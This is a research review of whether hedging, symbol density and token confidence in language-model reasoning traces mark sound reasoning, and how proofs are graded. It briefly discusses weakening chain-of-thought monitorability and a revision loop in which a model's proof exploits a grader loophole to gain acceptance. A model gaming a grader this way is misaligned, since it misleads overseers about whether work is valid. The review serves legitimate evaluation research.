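| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most models, then, much of the consistency comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging. There is less reason to think that "perhaps" expresses more doubt than "probably" on every task.

The study may not apply directly to reasoning traces. Its instructions called for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence, used only when the model was uncertain. No such rules apply to traces, so their hedges could be less consistent. Repeated sampling also measures uncertainty differently from token probabilities, because a model can word a claim in many ways without contradicting it.

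### Where "wait" comes from

A model's use of a reflection word also depends on its training text. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced "wait" through the training of open models and found that it usually comes from that text. Reports on reasoning models have described the word becoming more frequent during reinforcement learning, as if models discovered it while learning to check their work.

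In 18 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model that rarely or never wrote "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of them still wrote the word less than once per 20,000 tokens. The accuracy of one, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and it wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Its base model scored so low partly because of the prompt format. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that learned from written reasoning traces used the word, typically 3.5 times per 1,000 tokens.

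In OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens in the stage that added reasoning traces to the training data. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to 12.7. Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait" and then trained it with their own reinforcement learning method. The model stopped using the word, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

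How often a model writes "wait" depends heavily on its training, and a model can become much more accurate without using the word. It may still be reconsidering its work but using different words to do so. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, for example, rarely wrote "wait", yet it started sentences with "but" about 98 times per 1,000 tokens. *SELFDOUBT* (2026), a method for measuring uncertainty from reasoning traces, builds a separate list of hedges for each model because a fixed list can miss hedges that a particular model uses.

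A hedging word can still be informative if the model inherited it. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the start of a correct solution and a copy with one arithmetic error, then recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the starts with an error and 19.9% of those without one. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. Used as a yes-or-no detector of the error, "wait" would then have an AUROC of about 0.74, so the model is clearly more likely to write it after this kind of error.

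Most uses of "wait" could be false alarms, because most steps are correct. If 5% of passages contained an error, only about 13% of uses of "wait" would follow one, even at the later rates. The test also covers only arithmetic errors that the researchers inserted. A model may be worse at noticing its own mistakes, especially when it is confident in them.

### Does voicing doubt help?

Hedging may be useful even if it is an imprecise sign of uncertainty. Because each new token depends on the text before it, writing "is that correct?" makes a check more likely to follow. Kim and colleagues argue that this helps models recover from mistakes that produce no visible contradiction.

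Their most direct evidence comes from wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base to problems from AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500. They cut each solution off 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of the way through and had the model continue, with or without an expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" The cue doesn't identify the error, but with it the models recovered about 15% of the wrong solutions. Some of these recoveries would have happened without the cue, because a fresh continuation can avoid an error that came after the cut. But when the cut was at 90%, recovery without a cue fell almost to zero, while the cues still helped.

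This is good evidence that doubt can cause a model to correct itself. It doesn't show that adding doubt everywhere would improve accuracy, because the experiment included only solutions already known to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a cue leads it to correct six of the 40 wrong solutions (15%). If the cue also leads it to change six of the 60 right solutions to wrong ones (10%), its accuracy stays the same.

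Kim and colleagues also tested the effect of removing doubt. When they stopped two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models from writing nine words, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", performance fell by around 10%. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways, so the researchers next trained five models on 800 of their own correct solutions, written under an instruction not to express doubt. All five then solved fewer of the 30 AIME24 problems:

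| Model | Problems solved before training | Problems solved after training without doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 15 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 24 | 13 |

The first three models each solved only two to four fewer problems, which could be due to chance. The largest model solved 11 fewer, which is harder to explain by chance. But it was compared with itself before this training, not with a model trained on 800 ordinary solutions. Solutions that express no doubt are probably also shorter and may contain fewer checks, so the loss can't be attributed to the missing hedging words alone.

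In the reverse experiment, training on 800 solutions that contained "wait" an average of 77 times each raised the AIME24 accuracy of some Qwen models by up to 2.6 times, but made other models much worse. Kim and colleagues found that the models that got worse had given such words a much lower probability before this training.

They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose that, whenever uncertainty about the answer is above a level η, the model writes an expression of doubt with probability at least ρ, and that each one reduces the uncertainty by at least δ. If the uncertainty starts at H₀, the expected number of steps before it falls to η is at most

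(H₀ − η) / (ρδ).

With H₀ = 2 nats, η = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 300 steps. The proof is valid, but it assumes that every expression of doubt is informative while the model remains uncertain, which is the main point in dispute.

Data from Kim and colleagues suggest that many expressions of doubt are unnecessary. When four reasoning models questioned their work without any visible error, the solution had gone wrong in only 24.4% of cases on average. Kim and colleagues reply that an unreliable warning is still better than none for errors that leave no other sign. That seems right when a check takes little computation and usually leaves a correct solution intact. However, GPT-5 judged which doubts were justified, and such judgements can be unreliable. In a small test by Kou and colleagues, human annotators found that revisions became more frequent during training, while one of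 two AI judges found the opposite.

These results are compatible with those of Scalena and colleagues, because doubt can help while the answer is still open, and much of the hedging in a trace comes after the answer has settled. They stopped traces near the commitment boundary and saved up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that models could drop many late checks, but not that they would do as well without the earlier ones.

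Considering alternatives may do more than hedging words to make a model's stated confidence informative. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) put 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and had it state its confidence as a percentage. The AUROC of this confidence rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, longer reasoning made the confidence more informative without making the answers more accurate.

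Given only DeepSeek's reasoning trace, GPT-4o-mini predicted DeepSeek's answer, and its uncertainty about that answer identified errors almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 versus 0.851). Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no usable sense of its uncertainty until it has written out alternatives. That conclusion is too strong, because a model's activations may hold information that it doesn't state when asked. The AUROCs also compare confidence across different questions, so both models may have scored well partly by recognising which questions were hard. Still, the experiment suggests that a reader can detect a model's uncertainty by following the content of its trace instead of counting its hedges.

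Hedging words can show what a model is unsure of only if the model writes its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without a written trace. When a model reasons this way, its text may contain no sign of what it was unsure of.

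## Do equations and dense text mark sound reasoning?

There is little evidence that equations or dense text mark sound reasoning. No published study appears to have tested whether correct solutions contain a larger share of symbols than incorrect solutions to the same problem. Equations make errors easier to catch, and models tend to be more certain when writing equations, but neither fact makes a symbolic step more likely to be valid. Researchers have tested more directly whether the amount of information each step adds is a sign of sound reasoning, with mixed results.

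### Two kinds of density

Symbol density, the share of symbols in a text, differs from information density, the amount of new, hard-to-predict content in each step. A solution that repeats one equation a hundred times has high symbol density but adds almost no information after the first line.

Symbol density depends on the counting rule. The sentence "So x = 1/2." has eight characters, not counting spaces, and five of them belong to the formula, which gives a density of 0.63. Models often write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which one half is `\frac{1}{2}`. Written this way, the sentence has 16 characters, 13 of them in the formula, so its density rises to 0.81 although its meaning is the same. A rule that counts digits and signs but not letters gives 0.50 for both versions.

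The subject matters too, since algebra needs more equations than most combinatorics. Both models that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues tested did better at algebra. If a study pooled the two subjects, that difference alone could make equations look like a sign of good reasoning.

Older research used symbols to identify the kind of question. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) studied when written reasoning improves accuracy. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, up to 95% of the improvement came from questions where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. This shows where written reasoning helped the models of the time, but not whether one solution to a question is better than another because it has more equals signs.

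Symbols can even help without carrying any calculation. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, gave the model PaLM-62B worked examples before each grade-school math problem. It solved 27.4% of the problems with ordinary examples and 25.7% when Greek letters replaced the numbers, so that "5 + 4 = 9" became "α + λ = π". Without any worked reasoning, it solved 10.1%.

### A false proof in symbols and a sound one in words

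A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 is almost entirely algebra. It starts with two equal numbers, a and b, that are not zero:

| Line | Step | Values if a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = b | Assumption | 1 = 1 |
| a² = ab | Multiply by a | 1 = 1 |
| a² − b² = ab − b² | Subtract b² | 0 = 0 |
| (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) | Factorise | 0 = 0 |
| a + b = b | Divide by a − b | 2 = 1 |
| 2b = b | Replace a with b | 2 = 1 |
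| 2 = 1 | Divide by b | 2 = 1 |

Five of the six steps after the assumption are valid. The other divides by a − b, which is zero because a equals b. This is the kind of fault that Mang and colleagues found most often in their model's correct answers.

The opposite case is a puzzle about a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Each domino covers two neighbouring squares, and the question is whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares without overlapping. They can't, and the proof needs no symbols:

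Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves more squares of one colour than of the other. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so each domino covers one square of each. Any arrangement of dominoes therefore covers the same number of squares of each colour and can't cover all the remaining squares.

Every step follows from the layout of the board or from an earlier step, so the proof is rigorous. One could add symbols by numbering the rows r and columns c from 1 to 8 and colouring each square by whether r + c is odd or even. The removed corners would have sums of 2 and 16, both even, and every domino would cover one square with an odd sum and one with an even sum. This version has a higher symbol density, but it is the same argument and no more rigorous.

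These examples show that symbols are neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound argument. Symbol density could still correlate with validity, but finding out requires data.

### Symbols make errors easier to catch

The false proof also shows that equations can be quick to check. Anyone who substitutes 1 for both letters will find the error at the fifth line without following the argument. A sentence like "the remaining case is similar" has no such quick test.

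Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, found a similar pattern when a language model judged the steps. They started with 450 solutions to competition problems, written by models and marked correct at every step by people. A language model then rewrote one step in each so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, saw the earlier steps and decided whether the rewritten one followed.

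o4-mini caught 92.0% of the planted errors. The steps it caught had an average symbol density of 0.235, compared with 0.139 for those it missed. Caught and missed steps had almost the same average length (11.9 and 11.8 words), so length doesn't explain the difference. Missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute", while caught ones more often contained fractions and square roots. Mittal and Arike suggest that symbols give the judge something definite to compare with earlier steps.

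This doesn't show that symbolic steps are more often right, because every step in the comparison was wrong. The average for missed errors also comes from only about 36 steps. o4-mini also rejected 10.4% of the original, correct steps. If those false alarms were concentrated in symbolic steps too, o4-mini may have been more likely to reject symbolic steps whether or not they contained an error.

Symbolic steps can still be more reliable than verbal ones after a check, because their errors are easier to catch. Suppose 10% of both symbolic and verbal steps are wrong, and a judge rejects 10% of the correct steps of each kind. If the judge catches 95% of the symbolic errors and 85% of the verbal ones, about 0.6% of the accepted symbolic steps will be wrong, compared with 1.8% of the accepted verbal steps. This difference comes entirely from the check, so counting symbols without checking the steps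 doesn't help a reader find more reliable reasoning.

Symbol density is also a poor guide to missing steps. In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted random steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. As the share of deleted steps rose from 10% to 70%, o4-mini's average rating fell from 3.75 to 2.91. Reference ratings by GPT-4.1, which also had the complete solution, fell from 3.47 to 2.17. Random deletion should leave symbol density about the same on average, so a score based on it would barely change.

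### Confident text is often symbolic

Symbols may also explain part of what confidence scores measure. Zeng and colleagues, who proposed the TokenProbe score, examined the text in the most and least confident parts of 20 solutions by Qwen3-4B to AMC and AIME problems. Half of the solutions were right and half wrong. From each, they took the five ten-token windows with the highest log-probabilities relative to the rest of the solution and the five with the lowest, then labelled the main content of all 200:

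| Main content | 100 most confident windows | 100 least confident windows |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 98 | 4 |
| Decisive reasoning | 1 | 27 |
| Formula or theorem | 1 | 2 |
| Connecting phrases | 0 | 10 |
| Hedging or repetition | 0 | 57 |

One of the confident windows was part of the calculation 2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸, while one of the least confident came from the question "Wait, is there a way that this answer could be wrong?"

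Fifty of the confident windows came from wrong solutions. At least 48 of those 50 were mainly symbols, since only two confident windows in the whole sample were not. A model can therefore be at its most confident while writing equations in a wrong solution.

Zeng and colleagues call the confident windows "core" and treat the rest as redundant. That description fits the hedging, but 27 of the uncertain windows contained decisive reasoning. The choice of a method is probably harder to predict than the algebra that follows. However, the sample is small and covers only the extremes of each solution.

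The mix of symbols and words in a text can affect any average of token confidence. If symbols always have a log-probability of −0.05 and words −0.40, a solution with 60% symbols averages −0.19, and one with 30% symbols averages −0.295. The more symbolic solution has a higher average confidence, although each kind of token has the same log-probability in both.

In this simplified case, TokenProbe would measure only symbol density. Every symbol has a log-probability above the solution's average and every word has one below it, so the scores would be 0.6 and 0.3, the same as the shares of symbols.

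The probabilities of real symbols and words overlap, so the relationship will be weaker. But Zeng and colleagues did not control for the share of symbols when they found that TokenProbe predicted correctness within problems. Comparing symbols only with symbols, and words only with words, would show how much of the prediction comes from the type of text.

Confident passages seem to matter more to the final answer than uncertain ones. Zeng and colleagues deleted 20% of the tokens in Qwen3-4B's reasoning traces and had the model answer again. On MATH, correctness fell by 2.6% when they deleted confident windows, 1.1% with random windows and 0.8% with uncertain ones. These effects are small, and they show which text the model used but not whether that text was valid, because a wrong intermediate result can influence an answer as much as a right one.

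### The missing test

A direct test of symbol density would collect correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, count symbols with a fixed rule, and calculate a within-problem AUROC, controlling for length. It would need to grade the steps as well as the answers. The closest existing studies test other features of the text.

Han-yu Wang's analysis, which controls for the puzzle and the length of the trace, also measured the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total. The ratio is low in repetitive text. It was 0.004 lower in correct traces than in failed ones on H-ARC (p = 0.006) but 0.041 higher on Cortes (p = 0.001), so varied wording was a weak sign of failure on the first task and a sign of success on the second.

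*CoRA* (2026), which presents a method for aligning a model's confidence with its written reasoning, tested how well surface features of the wording predict a correct answer. Many AUROCs on medical and science questions were between 0.50 and 0.60. Results were better on the mathematics questions of MathQA, where the AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.592 after standard GRPO training and 0.741 after training with the new method. Wording can be more informative in mathematics, but how much depends on the training. The AUROCs are for surface features as a group, so they don't show what equations contribute.

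Checking equations is more promising than counting them. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) scores a trace by the fraction of its equations that an algebra system confirms, so "48 − 3 = 44" lowers the score even if the plan is right. However, a true equation can still be the wrong step. *C2-Faith* creates some of its errors by replacing a statement like "5! = 120" with "4! = 24", which is true but doesn't follow from the preceding steps. *Detection Is Not Enough* therefore also checks whether each step uses values from the question or from earlier steps, and whether the trace ever computes the quantity the question asks for.

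*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) shows why such checks matter even when a solution is written entirely in equations. It used grade-school problems and traces that a program could verify. On problems that required 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23. All the traces had the same symbolic form, so a reader couldn't use the form to tell which were valid.

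### How much information does each step add?

A solution can be full of true equations and still make no progress. Zeng and colleagues describe a model, trained on shortened solutions, that had to simplify √(2.5² − 0.7²) / (2.7 − 2.5). It correctly computed 2.5² = 6.25 and 0.7² = 0.49, but then wrote 6.25 − 0.25 instead of 6.25 − 0.49. It repeated "6.25 − 0.25 = 6.25 − 0.25" 286 times until it reached the output limit. An algebra system would confirm this equation because both sides are the same.

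Confidence scores do not protect against such loops. In another failed solution from the same experiments, 7,010 consecutive tokens had above-average log-probabilities.

A measure of information density should give repetition a low score, but researchers disagree about what counts as information. *Dual-Density Inference for Efficient Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured density in 500 traces from OpenAI's o1 by how much the text could be compressed. Repetitive text compresses well, so it scored low. The computational parts were 4.3 times as dense as the explanatory language but made up only about a third of the tokens.

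Token entropy would probably reverse this ranking. A general compression program has no way to predict "1470" after "70 × 21 =", so the calculation counts as dense when measured by compression. But a model that can multiply may be almost certain of the answer, in which case the entropy there is low.

Gwak and colleagues used entropy to test an idea from the psychology of language, the uniform information density hypothesis. It holds that speakers spread information as evenly as possible, which makes them easier to understand. The researchers split each reasoning trace into steps at the blank lines and defined a step's information density as its mean token entropy. They then rescaled the values so that the lowest in each trace was 0 and the highest was 1, and calculated two measures:

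- Global uniformity depends on the variance of the densities over the whole trace. A high variance means that the information is unevenly spread.
- Local uniformity depends on the number of unusually large jumps between neighbouring steps. In the main results, a jump counts if it is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change.

If the density falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 20 steps, the variance is 0.092 and there are no jumps, so the trace is uneven globally but smooth locally. If the density is instead 1 at one middle step and 0 at all the others, the variance is 0.048 and there are two jumps, one up and one down. Gwak and colleagues found that correct traces tended to resemble the steady decline.

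They tested this by sampling five traces per question and choosing one with each measure. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on two competitions with 30 problems each:

| Model and competition | Average of all traces | Highest self-certainty | Fewest jumps | Highest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 40 | 48 | 53 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BRUMO 2025 | 54 | 52 | 56 | 64 |
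| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2025 | 33 | 33 | 39 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, BRUMO 2025 | 40 | 34 | 44 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67 | 63 | 69 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, BRUMO 2025 | 68 | 71 | 70 | 61 |

Across the study's 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark, choosing the trace with the fewest jumps beat the average in ten and tied in two. Choosing the one with the highest variance beat the average in six, tied in one and did worse in five. This is fairly consistent evidence for local smoothness but weak evidence for global unevenness. Problem difficulty can't explain either result, because each choice is between traces for the same question.

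Trace length might explain the result for local smoothness. The measure counts jumps without dividing by the number of steps, so a longer trace has more chances to contain one. The trace with the fewest jumps may often be a short one, and shorter solutions were more often right in Mallappa's audit.

Very short traces can't have any jumps. Among n changes, none can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the average, so a trace needs at least 12 steps before any of its changes can exceed three. In one check, Gwak and colleagues cut the traces into steps of 2,048 tokens, and the traces with the most and the fewest jumps had identical accuracy in all nine comparisons. Twelve such steps take more than 22,000 tokens, so most traces probably had no jumps and the measure couldn't distinguish between them.

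Another check started each step at a word such as "but" or "wait". Traces with fewer jumps did better in seven of nine comparisons, but traces with higher variance did better in only four. *The Density of Thought* (2026) even found that lower variance in log-probabilities predicted correctness in models trained to imitate written examples (supervised fine-tuning). It uses a different measure from Gwak and colleagues, but it also describes density as a signal that depends on how a model was trained.

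Gwak and colleagues warn against treating entropy as a direct measure of "semantic progress, factual correctness, or logical soundness". High entropy can accompany useful exploration or confusion, and low entropy can accompany a justified conclusion or a premature one. They argue that the pattern of entropy across steps is more informative than its level, but that nobody should use their scores to certify a solution.

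One of their experiments supports this warning. Asking two models to explain their reasoning to a listener moved both measures towards the pattern of correct traces. Variance rose by about 6% for Qwen3-8B and 11% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, while jumps fell by about 29% and 18%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 67% to 63% and from 41% to 37%. These drops in accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, but the change in style improved both measures without making the answers more accurate.

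## Can these signals tell a rigorous proof from a persuasive one?

These signals probably can't tell a rigorous proof from a persuasive one, although no published study appears to have compared token uncertainty or hedging rates with human grades of whole proofs. Evidence from proof grading suggests that both would often fail, because a typical fault is to state an unproven claim as established fact.

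Proofs are the hardest test for two reasons. First, many can't be checked by comparing final answers. The problem "prove that √2 is irrational" includes the conclusion, so a wrong proof ends with the same sentence as a right one. Second, a proof is valid only if every step is valid. If each of 40 steps has a 98% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the whole proof has only a 45% chance.

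### How people grade proofs

In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The judges had all competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. They passed 43% of the proofs.

A proof could pass with a small slip or an easily fixed omission, provided it would earn at least five of seven points in a competition. But judges had to fail a proof that did any of the following:

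- called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious
- left out long algebra, even if it outlined the method
- generalised from a pattern without proving the properties it relied on
- cited a source or theorem that a quick online search couldn't find

The models were instructed to write out every step, so judges had to assume that a model couldn't derive any step it called trivial.

One proof by Grok 3 Mini shows why generalising from cases fails. Asked to show that three points lie on a circle inside any acute triangle, the model considered an equilateral triangle, calculated an example with another triangle, attributed the discrepancies to rounding errors, and concluded that the claim held for every acute triangle. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, often when the question had nothing to do with geometry. It did this where it seemed to be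 stuck, giving a citation instead of expressing uncertainty.

Final answers were a poor guide to whether the proofs were valid. On problems with a numerical answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 found the right answer about equally often, but also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A signal that perfectly identified correct final answers would therefore still fail to flag many of o3's invalid proofs.

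The corpus also has the closest available evidence on hedging. The prompt told models to say so clearly if they were unsure of a step. Yet models admitted that they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect proofs (less than 7%), and o3 wrote all but five of those 114. Even if no correct proof contained such an admission, using admissions to detect incorrect proofs would give an AUROC of only about 0.53. The count leaves out milder hedges such as "perhaps", which might be better at detecting incorrect proofs.

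Researchers could use the same corpus for a proper test. Judges graded eight o4-mini proofs for each of 60 problems, so researchers could compare hedge counts among proofs of the same problem. Another 1,216 proofs come from the open-weight models Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1, and researchers could run the text through those models again to estimate the token probabilities. They would need to be careful with words such as "trivially", because the judges' instructions penalise them. A count of such words could predict the grade without showing that a step was invalid.

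Human graders also make mistakes. When two judges graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues calculate from this that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming that the judges' errors were independent. But most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and a persuasive proof might lead both judges to overlook the same one, so the true error rate could be higher.

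### Premises that sound like background knowledge

Research-level proofs have failed in similar ways. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, started from First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished work. The mathematicians had described how leading models failed on them, and the paper sorts these failures into four types:

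| Type | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Invents a paper, lemma or attribution | Attributes nonexistent lemmas to real topologists |
| Premise smuggling | Asserts a substantial claim without proof or citation, as if it were background knowledge | Calls a false claim a "fundamental result" |
| Silent reformulation | Solves an easier problem and presents it as the original | Replaces the polynomials in the question with a simpler family |
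| Local-to-global gap | Proves each piece but not that the pieces fit together | Smooths a surface near every corner without checking that the changes are compatible |

The paper then audits eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the questions. All eight were wrong, and each depended on at least one smuggled premise. One question was whether two probability measures are equivalent, meaning that they give zero probability to exactly the same events. The correct answer is no. In one attempt, the model wrote that the first measure was equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the question, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

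Eight proofs are too few to show how common this failure is. One person audited them, and the three questions were chosen because models had already invented citations or relied on unacknowledged premises when answering them.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also built a detector for smuggled premises. It searches for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly", then uses a language model to check whether the sentence makes an important claim without support. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. All five sentences it confirmed were real faults, which the paper reports as 100% precision. However, the test contained no sound proofs, so it can't show how often the detector would flag a legitimate appeal to a well-known result. The four proofs it missed contained no such phrase, and some of them applied a real theorem where its conditions didn't hold.

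### Why the signals can miss them

A phrase such as "clearly" or "a fundamental result" is the opposite of a hedge. A solution that uses one of these phrases in place of an argument would look more certain to a reader who counts hedges.

A model may also assign high token probabilities to an invalid step, such as "Since f is continuous on (0, 1), it has a maximum by the extreme value theorem." The theorem requires a closed interval, which includes its endpoints, but (0, 1) excludes them. On that interval, the function f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as you like but has no maximum. With [0, 1] in place of (0, 1), the sentence would be correct and standard textbook wording. Because the two versions differ only in their brackets, a model could give most of the wrong one a high probability too.

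A symbolic derivation can also contain a smuggled premise. In one of the eight audited proofs, the model expanded a power of a sum with the formula from ordinary algebra, but the objects in the question require correction terms. The formula looks like a routine calculation, and models tend to be more certain when they write symbols.

Even if the model is uncertain about an unjustified premise, averaging token uncertainty over a long proof would mostly hide this, so scoring each sentence separately would be more likely to reveal it. Nobody seems to have measured token probabilities at such premises, so entropy may often rise there.

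False theorems would be useful for such a test, because any proof of one must contain an error. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *BrokenMath*, altered 501 competition problems from 2025 to make the statements false but plausible, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5 accepted the false statement 28.5% of the time, the lowest rate of the 11 models. The rate was 38.4% on problems that originally asked for a proof. It was 20.8% when GPT-5 could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. A warning sign would therefore be most useful on problems the model can't solve, where it is more likely to write an invalid proof.

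### How polished proofs mislead model graders

Expert grading is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models as graders. The models can follow an argument instead of counting words, and they do well at simple pass-or-fail decisions. On 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, a majority vote of five GPT-5 verdicts agreed with the human grade 90.8% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 64% of the time. Three of the four models that graded both their own and others' proofs were worst at grading their own. o3 correctly graded 76.9% of its own proofs, but at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three models.

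Partial credit is harder to judge. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 competition proofs from 0 to 7. Their best automatic grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 a correct solution and a marking scheme, then takes the median of five of its scores. ProofGrader's scores differed from the experts' by 0.926 points on average.

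One of ProofGrader's faults is what the researchers call "appearance of completeness". It gave high scores to proofs whose sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme, even when the central claim was false. In one case, most of the algebra was right, but the proof wrongly claimed that a whole range of values satisfied a key condition. ProofGrader also under-scored proofs about as often as it over-scored them. It sometimes penalised a model for an abandoned first attempt, even though the model then found a valid proof.

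When o3 graded without a correct solution or marking scheme, it over-scored weak proofs by 1.7 points on average. Some of this is unavoidable, because a proof that deserves zero can't be scored too low. But one proof of a 2022 Putnam problem got 7 points from o3 without these materials and 1 with them. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 cases where the materials made the most difference and found that 80% were sophisticated-looking proofs with fundamental errors. This suggests that polish misled the grader, but they don't report how many of the other flawed proofs looked equally polished.

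Revision can make the problem worse. In many systems, one copy of a model writes a proof, another grades it and lists its faults, and the first revises it until the grader accepts it. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe how this process can settle on a wrong proof that the grader accepts, which they call a cognitive well. They cite an evaluation of an earlier system whose grader gave solutions to 28 of 30 olympiad-style problems full marks five times each, although most of those solutions were completely wrong. They attribute this to a loophole in the grader's instructions.

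When Dang and colleagues ran the earlier system themselves, they found only one wrongly accepted solution. The grader accepted it five times in a row even though it contained the sentence "I have not found a complete solution". A simple search for admissions of failure would have caught this solution, but most wrong proofs in the Open Proof Corpus contained no such admission.

To address unsupported premises, their system extracts the claims on which a proof depends, removes the surrounding argument, and has fresh copies of the model try to prove each claim and its negation. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 55% on the 30 problems with this step and 34.3% without it, even when the version without it had a generous computing budget. An automatic grader with access to correct solutions produced both scores.

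They also made their grader stricter. It gave 6 or 7 points to 17.2% of the proofs that humans had scored 5 or lower, compared with 31.7% for a standard grader with a correct solution to refer to. But it also rejected 26.1% of good proofs, compared with 6.2% for the standard grader. If one proof in five is good, about 52% of the proofs the strict grader accepts would be good, compared with 43% for the standard one.

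In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested LLM graders on errors that people had inserted into correct solutions. The test set had 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences in score much more than small ones. In one setup, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored solutions 1.35 points too high on average, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored them 0.69 points too low.

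| Study | Measure of agreement | Between experts | Between the best model grader and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Same pass-or-fail verdict | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Scores within one point | 87.5% | 77.7% |
| Ospanov and colleagues, with a correct solution and marking scheme | Weighted kappa | 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| Ospanov and colleagues, without them | Weighted kappa | 0.76 | 0.53 |

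The last row is closest to the situation of someone with a new proof, since a new theorem has no correct solution or marking scheme to check against. The last two rows exclude Ospanov and colleagues' own grading method, which has a model argue for each possible score and also needs the correct solution.

### What a check in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, so confident wording has no effect. If the original proof uses "clearly" in place of an argument, the Lean version has to include that argument. Once the kernel accepts the proof, the formal theorem follows from its stated assumptions and Lean's axioms.

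The main remaining question is whether the formal theorem is the intended one. *FaithSieve* (2026), a method for checking proofs step by step, lists several ways the two can differ. The formal version might drop an assumption, refer to different objects, reverse an implication or weaken the claim. A smuggled premise can also reappear as an extra assumption or inside a definition. It is easier to find there because a reader has to check only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not the whole proof.

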